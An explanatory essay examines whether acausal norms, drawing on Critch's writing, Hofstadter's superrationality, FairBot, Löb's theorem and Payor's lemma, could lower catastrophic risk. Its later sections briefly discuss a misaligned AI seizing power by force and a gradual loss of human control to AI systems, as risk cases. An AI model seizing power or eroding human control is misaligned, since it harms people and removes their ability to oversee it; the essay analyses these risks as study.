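# Whether acausal cooperation norms can reduce catastrophic risk

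## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

Acausal reasoning means basing a choice on what it implies about other agents' choices, even though it cannot physically affect them. Some theorists think that agents who will never be in contact, such as civilisations in distant regions of the universe, could use this reasoning to settle on common rules of conduct. Such a rule is called an acausal norm, and each agent could work it out alone and expect the others to do the same. If these norms exist and forbid things like killing and conquest, they might offer some protection against atrocities (deliberate killing or cruelty on a large scale) and existential catastrophe (human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential).

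In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), the mathematician and AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued that these norms exist and that reflecting on them could make people somewhat kinder to one another. But he wrote that their existence is "not enough to automatically save us" from moral atrocities or existential risk.

### The argument in four premises

His reasoning for that limit runs roughly as follows.

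1. There are norms that widely separated agents could each find by reasoning about what agents in general would agree to.
2. People already have partial access to them. Moral philosophy, and to some extent theology, is a rough version of the same reasoning, and many ordinary human values probably came out of it.
3. People still treat one another badly in many ways.
4. So an agent does not obey a norm merely because the norm exists and the agent could find it. Norms are unlike laws of physics in this respect, and AI systems would probably not discover and obey them automatically either.

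Premise 1 is open to dispute. The hopeful claim that acausal norms can improve conduct depends on it, but the warning does not, because if no such norms exist, they cannot save anyone.

A LessWrong reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* objected to premise 2. The reviewer expected some overlap between human ethics and acausal norms, since both partly spell out rules that benefit everyone. But human ethics reflects biases from human nature and life on Earth, while acausal norms may depend on facts about the wider cosmos that humans don't know. For example, most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals, and there would then be a norm against them that humanity has missed. If many acausal norms are like this, ordinary decency is a poorer guide to them than premise 2 suggests.

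The step from premise 3 to premise 4 is sound, but bad behaviour shows only that the norms are not sufficient for good behaviour. It does not show how much worse people would behave without them, just as deaths among people wearing seat belts do not show that seat belts are useless. Critch denies only that the protection is automatic, and protection that is far from guaranteed can still halve a risk. Human behaviour is also only indirect evidence about AI systems, about which Critch offers a strong suspicion but little argument.

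Premise 3 also doesn't explain why people fall short. They might not know the norm, or they might know it and not care. In a later essay, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch (2026) separated recognising a norm from endorsing it and from adhering to it. Replying to a commenter, he recalled communities where he grew up in which most people were having premarital sex but would confidently have answered "bad" if told to match everyone else's answer on whether it was good or bad.

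### Choosing against a near-copy

Whether an acausal norm gives anyone a reason to act depends partly on an old dispute in decision theory, which the prisoner's dilemma illustrates. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered this puzzle in 1950 and Albert Tucker named it, according to the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter's *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983). Two players who cannot communicate each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs here come from Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985).

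| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You cooperate | $3 each | You get $0, the other $5 |
| You defect | You get $5, the other $0 | $1 each |

Suppose the other player is a near-copy of you, so whichever option you choose, you expect them to choose the same one nine times in ten.

Causal decision theory is the view that you should choose the act with the best expected effects. Your choice does not affect the near-copy's, so a causal reasoner assigns a fixed probability *q* to the near-copy cooperating and compares 3*q* dollars for cooperating with 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, for defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + *q* dollars, which is at least a dollar whatever *q* is and however similar the players are.

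Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. Cooperating is evidence that the near-copy will cooperate too, so its expected payoff is 0.9 × $3 = $2.70, against 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $5 = $1.40 for defecting. An evidential reasoner therefore cooperates. If the players choose alike with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting 5 − 4*p*, so cooperating is better when *p* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. The result depends on the correlation between the players, meaning how much one player's cooperating raises the probability that the other cooperates. With the near-copy, that probability rises from 10% to 90%.

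The 71% figure depends on these payoffs. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis gave each prisoner the chance to take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand alone. An evidential reasoner declines the thousand if the estimated chance of both prisoners choosing the same way, averaged over the reasoner's two options, exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the ratio of the thousand to the million. Here that threshold is 50.05%. Evidential reasoning therefore gives most support to norms that require little sacrifice to keep and bring large benefits when others keep them. Some theorists extend this reasoning to very distant agents and call it evidential cooperation in large worlds.

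Lewis would take the thousand, however alike the prisoners are. A prisoner's choice doesn't affect whether he gets the million, so taking the thousand always leaves him a thousand better off. Lewis's title refers to Newcomb's problem, in which the million depends on a prediction of the player's choice instead of on another prisoner, and he thought that a like-minded prisoner has the same role as the predictor. Defenders of the evidential view often point out that people who decline the thousand tend to end up richer. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, replies that doing well because of one's opportunities differs from doing well because of one's decisions, and describes another case in which the same objection counts against evidential reasoners. The dispute remains open, and an agent who takes the causal side can fully understand an acausal norm and still see no reason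 to restrain itself.

### Superrationality

Hofstadter reached cooperation by a different route. He asked twenty friends to each send him a single letter, C to cooperate or D to defect, which he would play against each of the other nineteen at the payoffs above. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19. He had hoped they would reason that if logic determines the answer, the answer is the same for all of them, just as two students in different states will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Everyone would then choose the same letter, so each friend would compare only $57 with $19 and choose C.

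He called players who reason this way superrational. Each relies on the others to be rational, to rely on everyone else's rationality, and so on. This condition is stricter than the evidential argument needs. An evidential reasoner can work with a 90% match, or far less in Lewis's game, but the superrational argument in its pure form assumes that the players are certain to reach the same conclusion.

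Fourteen of the friends defected and got $43 each, and the six who cooperated got $15 each. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the choice. He wanted to cooperate but could find no justification, since his choice would not affect anybody else's. Scott Buresh came closer to what Hofstadter had in mind. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed that the others were like him, and predicted six or seven cooperators. Then he worked out that defecting would pay about three times as much if he was right, and defected. He had used his own inclinations as evidence about what the others would do, but didn't treat his final decision as evidence too.

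The cooperators Hofstadter quotes did not reason as he did either. One tossed a coin, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better about the smaller sum, and Charles Brenner did not want to appear in an international magazine as a defector. The twenty participants were Hofstadter's friends, so they do not represent people in general. But he thought them all very bright, and his letter came close to giving them the argument.

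Fear, as well as greed, can break such an agreement. In a variant that Hofstadter credits to the mathematician Bob Wolf, twenty people each sit before a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but a single push leaves all those who refrained with nothing. Nobody gains by cheating an otherwise unanimous group, so the only reason to push is fear that someone else will. A player who wants the most money on average does better by refraining only if there is more than a 10% chance that all nineteen others refrain. If the others choose independently, each must be about 89% likely to refrain. Reasoning from oneself to others was supposed to support cooperation, but here it destroys it through what Hofstadter describes as "reverberant doubt". A player wavers slightly, infers that the rest must be wavering too, becomes alarmed, wavers more, and ends up pushing.

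### Norms, trades and punishment

An acausal trade is an exchange between parties that have no contact, in which each does what the other values because it predicts that the other will do the same. In Critch's example, one civilisation cares about animals and another about beautiful paperclips, so the first makes some paperclips and the second gives some animals happy lives. In the usual account, each learns about the other by simulating it. Critch thinks that simulating partners and trading with them one at a time are both less efficient ways to reach agreement than reasoning about what agents in general would accept. He also thinks that results in logic such as Payor's lemma suggest that agents can reason about one another's reasoning without going on forever.

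A norm therefore doesn't require knowing what any particular stranger wants. His leading candidates concern boundaries, such as a person's skin or a national border, which others should cross only with consent. Under such a norm, the safety of a person in danger would depend on whether the rule covers her and the people near her follow it, whereas a trade would protect her only if some distant party valued her safety and had something to give in return.

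Most norms that people live by are backed by punishment. The ecologist Garrett Hardin, whom Hofstadter discusses at length, wanted society to restrain population growth with penalties, as it does other behaviour with parking tickets and jail sentences. He thought appeals to conscience would only favour people without one. A fine can deter a driver who has never thought about what other drivers would conclude in his place, but no distant civilisation can fine anybody on Earth. The nearest thing to a sanction in *Acausal normalcy* is an embargo, where civilisations refuse certain kinds of acausal trade, which threatens only agents that want the trade. In the later essay, Critch adds that keeping simple, widely recognised norms makes an agent a more attractive partner and spares it retaliation. Where the parties can meet, those are causal reasons, and a causal reasoner would accept them too.

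This matters especially for atrocities, because killers and victims interact directly. Law, fear of reprisal and conscience already influence killers, and people had rules against murder long before anyone proposed deriving them acausally. An acausal basis for such a rule protects people only if it changes what someone does.

### Three answers and five steps

One possible answer is that acausal norms can substantially lower the chance of atrocity or existential catastrophe. Hofstadter's hopes leaned this way. He thought the United States and the Soviet Union were stuck in an arms race because each failed to see how alike they were, and that sanity would begin with recognizing this.

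Critch's own answer is more modest: the norms may improve conduct somewhat, and that is worth having, but safety has to come from elsewhere.

The remaining possibility is that the norms bring no benefit and perhaps some harm. The LessWrong reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* suggested that humanity's treatment of animals may already count as defection, in which case others could feel free to defect against humanity. Thinking about acausal trade may also harm people directly. Critch says several people told him it had damaged the mental health of others they knew, though he blames dwelling on the worst imaginable trades.

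It is easier to choose between these answers after tracing how one norm might prevent one disaster. Suppose a general is deciding whether to have the inhabitants of a captured town killed. An acausal norm can save them only if five conditions are met.

1. Derivation. The general, or someone he listens to, must be able to work out that agents in general would settle on a rule against such killing.
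2. Coverage. The rule must apply to these people in these circumstances. A rule against killing members of one's own side will not help them, and neither will one with a generous exception for war.
3. Motive. He must have a reason to comply even where he could escape punishment. On the causal view, what distant agents would do in his place gives him none, though he may have others.
4. Compliance. He must actually hold back, in spite of orders, anger, or the suspicion that the enemy would not do the same.
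5. Effect on the outcome. His holding back must keep the inhabitants alive. If his superiors replace him the next morning with someone more willing, the norm has improved his conduct and saved nobody.

If any one of these steps fails, the whole chain fails. If each step has a four in five chance of succeeding, given that the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole chain holds about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The four in five figure is invented, and the true odds surely differ from step to step. The town's case is also easier than others, because its fate depends mainly on one man. If any of a thousand people could cause the disaster alone, the norm would have to restrain all of them.

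## How agents out of contact could arrive at the same norm

Derivation, the first of the five steps, involves a circular dependency. An agent may be willing to keep a rule only if others keep it, while the others' willingness depends on what they expect that agent to do. People in contact can resolve this by talking. Researchers have mostly used computer programs that play the prisoner's dilemma to study whether agents can resolve it by reasoning alone.

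### Simulation and its regress

Suppose a program chooses its move by running the other program and copying the answer. This works against a program that always defects, but against another copier it never finishes, because the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on. Two civilisations that try to learn about each other by simulation, as in the usual story about acausal trade, face the same regress. Limiting the number of levels would end the regress, but the innermost simulation would still need to get an answer some other way, and every level above would copy that answer.

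A little randomness stops the regress. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes a program that Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher on cooperation between AI systems, introduced in 2019. The program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and cooperates only if the simulated program does. When two of these programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates outright, so all the programs above it cooperate too. If ε is 5%, the chain is 20 programs long on average.

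The drawback is that this program sometimes cooperates with defectors. At Hofstadter's payoffs, a program that always defects earns $1.20 on average against it (0.05 × $5 + 0.95 × $1), still much less than the $3 it could have earned by cooperating.

Simulation might still work, but in *Acausal normalcy* Critch prefers that agents write arguments or formal proofs about each other. A proof can refer to the other agent's reasoning without carrying it out, so it can be finite even when the two agents are reasoning about each other.

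### Programs that read each other's code

The formal work began in the 1980s with a modified prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code as input and then chooses whether to cooperate or defect. According to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each found the same simple solution, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Ken Binmore studied a similar exchange of code but still thought cooperation was irrational.

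Moshe Tennenholtz reached the identical-code solution again in 2004 and called it a program equilibrium, meaning a set of programs, one per player, such that no player would gain by submitting a different one. If you submit the identical-code program, I earn $3 by submitting it too. If I submit anything else, your program defects and I earn at most $1.

This scheme works only if the two programs match character for character. Oesterheld told Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that an extra space would break it. So would writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" in place of "if they are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect". Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but players who write their programs separately, perhaps years apart, are very unlikely to produce the same one. Tennenholtz's equilibrium therefore shows that cooperation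 can be stable once the players have coordinated, but not how players out of contact would coordinate.

Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that could recognise a cooperative partner whatever its code looked like. Their simplest one, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs, so FairBot can use these axioms to prove facts about what programs do.

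When FairBot plays a second FairBot, each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem to fit this description, and Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, settles which one occurs. In the notation used here, □*p* means "there is a proof of *p*". The theorem is that if the axioms prove □*p* → *p* (if *p* has a proof, then *p* is true), they also prove *p*.

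Let *A* stand for "the first FairBot cooperates" and *B* for "the second FairBot cooperates". Their code implies □*B* → *A* and □*A* → *B*. A proof that both cooperate would yield a proof that each does, which would make both cooperate, so □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*). By Löb's theorem, there is then a proof from the axioms that both cooperate, so both programs cooperate if they search long enough to find it.

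Two FairBots still cooperate if they are written in different programming languages, and even if their axioms differ somewhat. FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its axioms prove only true statements. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats a pair of FairBots as a program equilibrium because they cooperate and neither player can gain by switching to another program.

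FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a waste. So they built PrudentBot, which keeps FairBot's test but cooperates only if it can also prove, with slightly stronger axioms, that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. With Hofstadter's payoffs, the programs earn the following.

| | Against an exact copy | Against a rewritten copy | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
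| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical-code program | $3 | $1 | $5 | $1 |
| FairBot | $3 | $3 | $3 | $1 |
| PrudentBot | $3 | $3 | $5 | $1 |

The pure version of FairBot has unlimited time to look for proofs. Barasz and colleagues noted that a version with a limit on proof length would also work if the limit was high enough. Critch (2016, published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019) proved a form of Löb's theorem for agents with bounded resources and used it to obtain cooperation between them. Unlike cooperation based on the identical-code test, this cooperation depends little on how the other program is built.

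### Payor's lemma

A later, simpler result, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), uses a lemma by James Payor to prove cooperation within a group. The lemma is that if the axioms prove □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, they prove *x*.

The proof needs ordinary logic and two rules about □. Necessitation is the rule that if the axioms prove *p*, they also prove □*p*. Distributivity is the rule that if □(*p* → *q*) and □*p* hold, so does □*q*. The axioms prove every statement in the table. The readings on the right follow *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, where *x* means that everyone in a group cooperates, and a group is "trustworthy" if a proof that it will cooperate guarantees that it will.

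| Line | Statement | Reason | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | *x* → (□*x* → *x*) | Ordinary logic: if *x* is true, anything implies it | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy |
| 2 | □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*) | Line 1, necessitation and distributivity | If the group provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy |
| 3 | □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* | The assumption | If the group is provably trustworthy, it cooperates |
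| 4 | □*x* → *x* | Lines 2 and 3 together | The group is trustworthy |
| 5 | □(□*x* → *x*) | Line 4 and necessitation | The group is provably trustworthy |
| 6 | *x* | Lines 3 and 5 together | The group cooperates |

To apply the lemma to two programs, Alice and Bob, let *E* mean that both cooperate. Each program looks for a proof of □*E* → *E* and cooperates if it finds one. It follows from the programs' code that □(□*E* → *E*) → *E*, the assumption on line 3 with *E* in place of *x*. By the lemma, the axioms prove *E*. Neither program runs the other, so no regress can start.

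The same argument also works for larger groups, whose members can use different proof systems as long as each system includes Peano Arithmetic. The argument takes about six lines of logic, compared with about eighteen for one that first has to prove Löb's theorem.

The shorter proof leads to the same kind of agent as the original FairBot, at least for two players. Payor's condition for cooperating is roughly "I can prove that if I provably cooperate, you will too". A commenter on the 2023 post showed that a program with this rule cooperates exactly when it can prove that its partner will. *Is there only one FairBot?* also finds Payor's condition equivalent to the original FairBot. Payor's proof is an easier route to a known result, and perhaps holds up better under uncertainty.

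### Against a program that always defects

Suppose Bob always defects. Alice can prove from his code that *E* is false. Because *E* is false, □*E* → *E* is true only if *E* has no proof. To prove □*E* → *E*, Alice would therefore have to prove that her axioms never prove *E*, which amounts to proving that they never lead to a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency. Alice's search fails, she defects, and each player gets $1.

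One commenter on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* was unsettled that Alice would cooperate if she could prove that no argument for mutual cooperation exists, and thought this a self-destructive property for an agent to give itself. The reply in the discussion was that she can never prove it. This is true of the idealised program, but a real program has limits on its search, and it may be provable from the axioms that *E* has no proof below a given length. If Alice tests only what would follow from a short proof of *E*, a long enough search could show that no such proof exists. Her test would then succeed only because its premise is false, and she would cooperate with a defector. A practical version therefore has to set both the length of a short proof and the limit on the search carefully. The comments include a sketch of one that uses short, medium and long proofs, but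 the commenter who proposed it had not yet worked out the calculations precisely.

This result is only partly encouraging for a norm. An agent like Alice does not let other agents exploit it, but it has no influence on the ones that try. The proof protects nobody from Bob, because he defects either way.

### What the proofs take for granted

All of these results assume that each program has the other's code. Tennenholtz's equilibrium also requires the two programs' code to be identical. Barasz and colleagues dropped that requirement, but their approach still needs a perfectly reliable exchange of code and may need impossibly long computations. Critch reduced the computation needed, but a program that proves things about another program's behaviour still needs a correct description of that program.

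Barasz and colleagues answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results mean that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. They saw only the slightest analogy between their programs and people who read each other's psychology. Governments and corporations may come closer, but Barasz and colleagues did not think the results applied straightforwardly to them either.

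Oesterheld gave Filan an example where the model fits better. A charity that lets an AI system manage its donations could publish the system's code, and another charity could publish its own in return. This requires the charities to be in contact, so a civilisation beyond the reach of any signal couldn't do it.

Payor's lemma can be applied without having any agent's code if the group is defined by its method. Let *x* be "every agent that runs this check keeps the rule", where the check is a search for a proof of □*x* → *x*. Members of the group satisfy the lemma's assumption by definition, so *x* follows. This establishes what such agents would do, but it doesn't establish how many of them there are or whether the general outside the captured town is one.

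An agent has at best probabilities about strangers, and Löb's theorem works poorly with probabilities. *Comparing Payor and Löb*, a post from November 2025, points out that under certainty an agent can prove it is reliable about *x* exactly when it can prove *x*, whereas an uncertain agent can be confident that its estimate of *x* is accurate while thinking *x* unlikely. Cooperation through Löb's theorem is also very sensitive to how strong each agent's axioms are, particularly for agents that use the theorem as a general way to make decisions. Barasz and colleagues had already found a version of this problem. They described a family of cautious FairBots that trust proofs only under stronger and stronger assumptions about the axioms. Every program in their framework that defects against a constant defector fails to cooperate with the most cautious of these FairBots.

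Payor's lemma looks more promising here because its proof uses only the two rules about □. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* offered a version for probabilities in 2023, but the LessWrong entry *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still described a probabilistic generalisation as a possibility. The LessWrong reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* was sceptical of the whole approach, pointing out that proof search is intractable and that nobody knows how to extend the arguments naturally far beyond FairBots. The reviewer did expect some mathematical justification of superrationality to exist. On that view, norms might still reach distant agents even if these particular proofs do not.

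### One proof, many norms

Even with perfect knowledge of one another's code, agents would still have to settle on a rule. Nothing in the six lines depends on *x* being good. Take a reversed FairBot, which defects if it can prove that the other program will defect, and otherwise cooperates. When two of these meet, Löb's theorem yields a proof that both defect, by the same steps that made two FairBots cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate because the programmer chose to have a proof trigger cooperation and to make defection the default.

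A commenter on *Comparing Payor and Löb* argued that being ready to bring about a terrible outcome because you expect it is a harmful kind of fatalism. Two states have a self-validating norm of sorts if each would attack once convinced that both were going to attack.

Agents willing to cooperate can also fail to do so because their rules differ. Suppose Alice's program will drive on the left once it can prove that the group is trustworthy about that rule, and Bob's program is the same except that its rule is to drive on the right. Alice can prove that Bob will never keep her rule, so her search fails just as it did against the constant defector. Bob's search fails for the same reason, and each treats the other as a defector. *Comparing Payor and Löb* points out that Critch's group strategy is a fixed strategy for a known game, and that somebody must already have said what counts as cooperation.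 Barasz and colleagues left a related problem open. In games with several attractive outcomes, the natural versions of FairBot and PrudentBot face a coordination or bargaining problem with each other, which the logic does not help solve.

FairBot and PrudentBot illustrate the difficulty. Both are unexploitable and they cooperate with each other, but FairBot also cooperates with a player who always cooperates, while PrudentBot exploits that player. No program does best against every opponent, which makes it hard to show that the better program wins in the long run. For any two programs in this framework that ever behave differently, there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other. Barasz and colleagues doubted that such arbitrary programs would arise naturally, but they had no formal way to exclude them.

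The agreement also might not take the form of norms at all. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* asked why civilisations wouldn't combine all their values into one joint goal and pursue that. Critch answered that they would first need to agree how to combine them. For example, suppose two civilisations are dividing ten planets, and the first gets two units of value from each planet while the second gets one. Maximising the sum of their values gives the first all ten planets, while maximising the product gives each five. Maximising the sum also rewards a party for exaggerating how much it cares, which maximising the product does not. Critch concludes that rules about the limits between agents come before any joint goal. The example also shows that two agents with identical facts and flawless logic can still be far from an agreement.

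### Focal points

Critch uses the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, or Schelling point, to explain how agents could arrive at the same norm without contact. A focal point is an option that people choose because it stands out and they expect it to stand out to others. Two friends who lose each other in Paris without telephones might both go to the Eiffel Tower. It need not be the best place to meet, and neither friend needs proof that the other will be there.

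In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch argues that what is common and what agents agree is desirable reinforce each other. A widespread practice is an obvious candidate for a rule, and a recognised rule makes the practice more widespread. He expects rules about boundaries to stand out as candidates. A skin or a border physically exists regardless of anyone's point of view, so an agent considering a rule about one can easily imagine many others considering the same rule. He also expects species not to settle on a rule against their own existence, because most species that exist want to exist. He thinks the norms are probably tolerant of civilisations that are slow to work them out, since everyone would prefer rules they can find in time.

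A rule that stands out can make agreement more likely even when agents often pick other rules. In an invented example, two agents each pick one of five rules independently. If the rules are equally prominent, the agents pick the same one 20% of the time. If each agent has a 60% chance of picking one favourite and a 10% chance of picking each of the others, they match 40% of the time (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²). The favourite doubles the rate of agreement, but the agents still pick different rules more often than not.

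How prominent a rule is also depends on who is considering it. The friends in Paris both know the city. Communities unlike those Critch grew up in would have converged on a different verdict about premarital sex. Agents in distant regions of the universe would share mathematics, perhaps physics, and the general situation of being an agent among others. This common ground may make boundaries more prominent to them than, say, fashions in clothing. But the reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* thought Critch had produced little compelling mathematics to support the central role of boundaries. Agents who notice the same boundaries could also adopt different rules about crossing them, since "cross only with consent" and "cross whenever you are the stronger" are both simple.

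Among people the problem is much smaller. The general does not need to infer from first principles that others reject the killing of captives, because he has already learned the rule through his language, his upbringing and probably his own army's regulations. Deriving the norm is therefore one of the easier steps for human atrocities, though acausal reasoning contributes little to this. The problem is greatest between minds with no common history, which is the theory's most ambitious application.

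### Whether reasoning can replace simulation

Another objection to Critch's preference for reasoning over simulation came from a commenter on *Acausal normalcy*, who suspected that there are no useful general patterns in what civilisations would agree to. If so, an agent that wanted the benefits of acausal trade with arbitrary partners would need perfectly accurate simulations of them, and norms would not avoid the demands of one-to-one trade.

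Another commenter had taken the opposite view, noting that people predict a good deal about one another using abstractions such as "government", "culture" and "economy", without simulating each citizen. Agreements among civilisations might have similar large-scale order, so an agent could run a rough simulation of the whole population and see which rules tend to emerge. The agent would then be combining the two methods, using simulation to estimate who is likely to be in the group and reasoning to work out what its members would accept.

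The combined method suits norms better than trades, since an agent that relies on a norm needs to know only whether others would keep one particular rule. Even this can depend on a detail. FairBot and PrudentBot differ by a single clause, and a rough model that missed it would be wrong about how PrudentBot treats defenceless agents. Crude readings can also mislead. Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs searched the opponent's code for particular words, and the winner, as he remembered it, contained those words but defected anyway.

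It is also unclear which population to simulate. The commenter who asked about joint goals thought that most participants might be misaligned AIs that other civilisations had built by accident. If so, a sample of imagined human-like societies would be badly unrepresentative.

Simulation has an advantage over proof when minds are opaque, which Critch's comparison leaves out. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that if the other program is something like a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible, whereas their kind of program only has to run it. This could make simulation the better method for two AI systems whose owners have exchanged copies. Simulation does not help with distant strangers, because running a mind requires a copy of it.

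Without any exchange, an agent can still use itself as a detailed model of other agents. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether Critch's proposal was the same as evidential cooperation in large worlds, which needs no simulation because it relies on similarity between agents. An agent that reasons this way can avoid most of the work of modelling strangers, but it learns only about minds like its own, and it has to accept that its choice is evidence about theirs.

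## What such norms would forbid and whom they would protect

A common rule among distant agents would help the people of the captured town only if it forbade killing them. A universal rule about radio frequencies, for example, would not help them. Critch's rule that boundaries should be crossed only with consent is much closer to what they need. He defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions, either in physical space or in an abstract space such as a computer network.

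### Boundaries and consent

Critch's examples range from a cell membrane to a national border, and include skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall and the separation between two social groups. A burglar and an invading army both break the rule, but an invited guest doesn't.

The idea also covers cases with no physical barrier. If you let me change your beliefs, I should give you true and helpful ones. One company shouldn't have free access to another's bank accounts. Aliens should get some form of consent from humanity before visiting Earth. A civilisation out of causal contact should do the same before it invades our surroundings with copies of itself, which somebody here would presumably have to build.

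Critch defends one such rule, "stealing is bad", in detail in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*. He defines stealing as violating the resource boundaries of something capable of mutual coordination, without its permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. Anything that makes plans needs some of its resources to stay where they are, and a society whose members must constantly guard their supplies against one another wastes effort on defence. A civilisation that endorses "stealing is bad" is therefore much easier to imagine than one that endorses "stealing is good". Agents trying to give the same answer as everyone else would notice this asymmetry and answer that stealing is bad.

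Critch thinks the same reasoning works between civilisations, because they too can be members of something larger. He concludes that agents would judge it bad for one civilisation to destroy another, or to demand its resources under threat of force. They would also judge it bad to irrevocably exclude a class, such as humans or AIs, from possible cooperation.

All these verdicts hold other things being equal, so "killing is bad" means only that killing counts against a plan. Critch doesn't claim that agents would easily agree on the exceptions for war, self-defence or emergencies. This is a serious gap in a norm against atrocity, because the general can accept that killing the townspeople is bad and still maintain that sparing them would endanger his army. The argument for the norm doesn't establish how much danger would justify killing them.

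### Accidents and gradual losses

Leaving exceptions aside, here is how a rule against crossing boundaries without consent applies to several disasters.

| Event | Whose boundary it crosses | Does the rule forbid it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genocide | The victims', and their community's | Yes |
| Conquest of another state | That state's | Yes |
| Deliberate release of an engineered disease | Everyone infected | Yes |
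| Accidental release of the same disease | Everyone infected, though nobody chose to cross | Unclear |
| Gradual loss of control to AI systems | Perhaps nobody's, if people agree to each step | Mostly no |
| Asteroid impact | Everyone's, but no agent causes it | No |

Norms against crossing others' boundaries without consent are hard to apply to accidents. Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a pandemic that would kill a billion people. It kills 10,000 people on average, but it will almost certainly cross nobody's boundary. Requiring consent for every risk would forbid driving, which endangers strangers, while requiring consent only for certain harm would allow the experiment. Agents would have to agree on a threshold between these, and no threshold is obvious enough for them all to choose it without communicating.

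A misaligned AI that seized power by force would plainly violate the rule. But its makers would not have intended this, so their decision to build it is more like the decision to run the experiment.

Gradual loss of control is an even harder case. People might hand over work and decisions to AI systems bit by bit, each time because it is convenient, until they can't take control back. One LessWrong commenter suggested that building large language models already amounts to consent, and that building them without understanding them is like signing demonic contracts unread. Critch's rule about giving people true beliefs would forbid obtaining such consent by deception. But if people knew the facts and still preferred the convenience, the rule would allow every step, even if nobody would have agreed to the end result. It is also unclear what the rule implies for people born later, who never consented.

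### Whether the rule extends to outsiders

Genocide is an easy case in the table, but its perpetrators don't usually regard the victims as members of their own group. A commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* pointed out that a civilisation that robs outsiders would find Critch's question about stealing unnatural. It would rather split the question in two, and would expect the common answers to be that stealing from the in-group is bad and stealing from the out-group is good.

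Critch replied that stealing between groups is stealing at the next scale up, where the groups are themselves members of a system that can prosper through trade or perish through internal strife. He granted that if the question were whether it is better to steal from the in-group or the out-group, the common answer might be the out-group.

His reply is convincing for groups that depend on one another, such as two trading nations, but less so for a conqueror and a people it could wipe out without consequences, because they hardly form a larger system whose survival depends on peace between them. Critch also relies on the idea that norms which work at many scales support bigger populations, and so supply more of the agents giving answers. The same commenter replied that if resources determine how much each agent counts, Critch is underweighting bacteria and single agents that have consumed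 their home planets.

Critch's definition of stealing leaves another gap. He wants a rule that a very wide range of beings could accept, so he excludes stable predation and parasitism, where everyone involved already expects the pattern of control. This exclusion can make the rule more widely acceptable, but it does so by protecting fewer victims. Read literally, the definition means that a sudden raid would count as stealing, while a long-settled system of slavery might not. His other verdicts, including one against coercive violations of boundaries, would still count against slavery.

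### One mind or many

Wei Dai, the commenter whose proposal for a joint goal came up earlier, later raised a different problem for boundaries. When he writes software with AI agents, he "kills" and "steals" from them all the time, by shutting down an agent that has gone wrong and reclaiming its resources. Suppose a whole civilisation consisted of countless agents aligned to a central superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans), and had taken over its planet by conquest or by mergers under threat of war. It might think stealing is good because asking permission wastes resources, or it might never consider stealing a moral question. Dai concluded that "stealing is bad" depends on conditions that may be temporary. In his account, people have different values because they can't align one another, and they gain only a limited amount by seizing resources because they can't create loyal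 agents to use them.

Critch questioned whether Dai's software agents are separate agents. If Dai constantly overrode their output, Critch said, it would be more natural to draw the boundary around him and the software together. Another commenter noted that these agents don't currently have resource boundaries to violate. Critch added that he had started from the observation that wherever agents persist, there are tendencies to respect their boundaries, rather than starting from human morality and looking for a justification. He then chose "stealing" as the nearest English word for taking things across a boundary.

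These replies deal fairly well with what happens inside Dai's civilisation. But humans would be outside it, and it had already acquired its planet by force or threats. Critch can answer that the civilisation would still say "bad" if it were trying to match everyone else's answer. Dai's point is that it may never have a reason to try, in which case the norm would not protect anyone from it.

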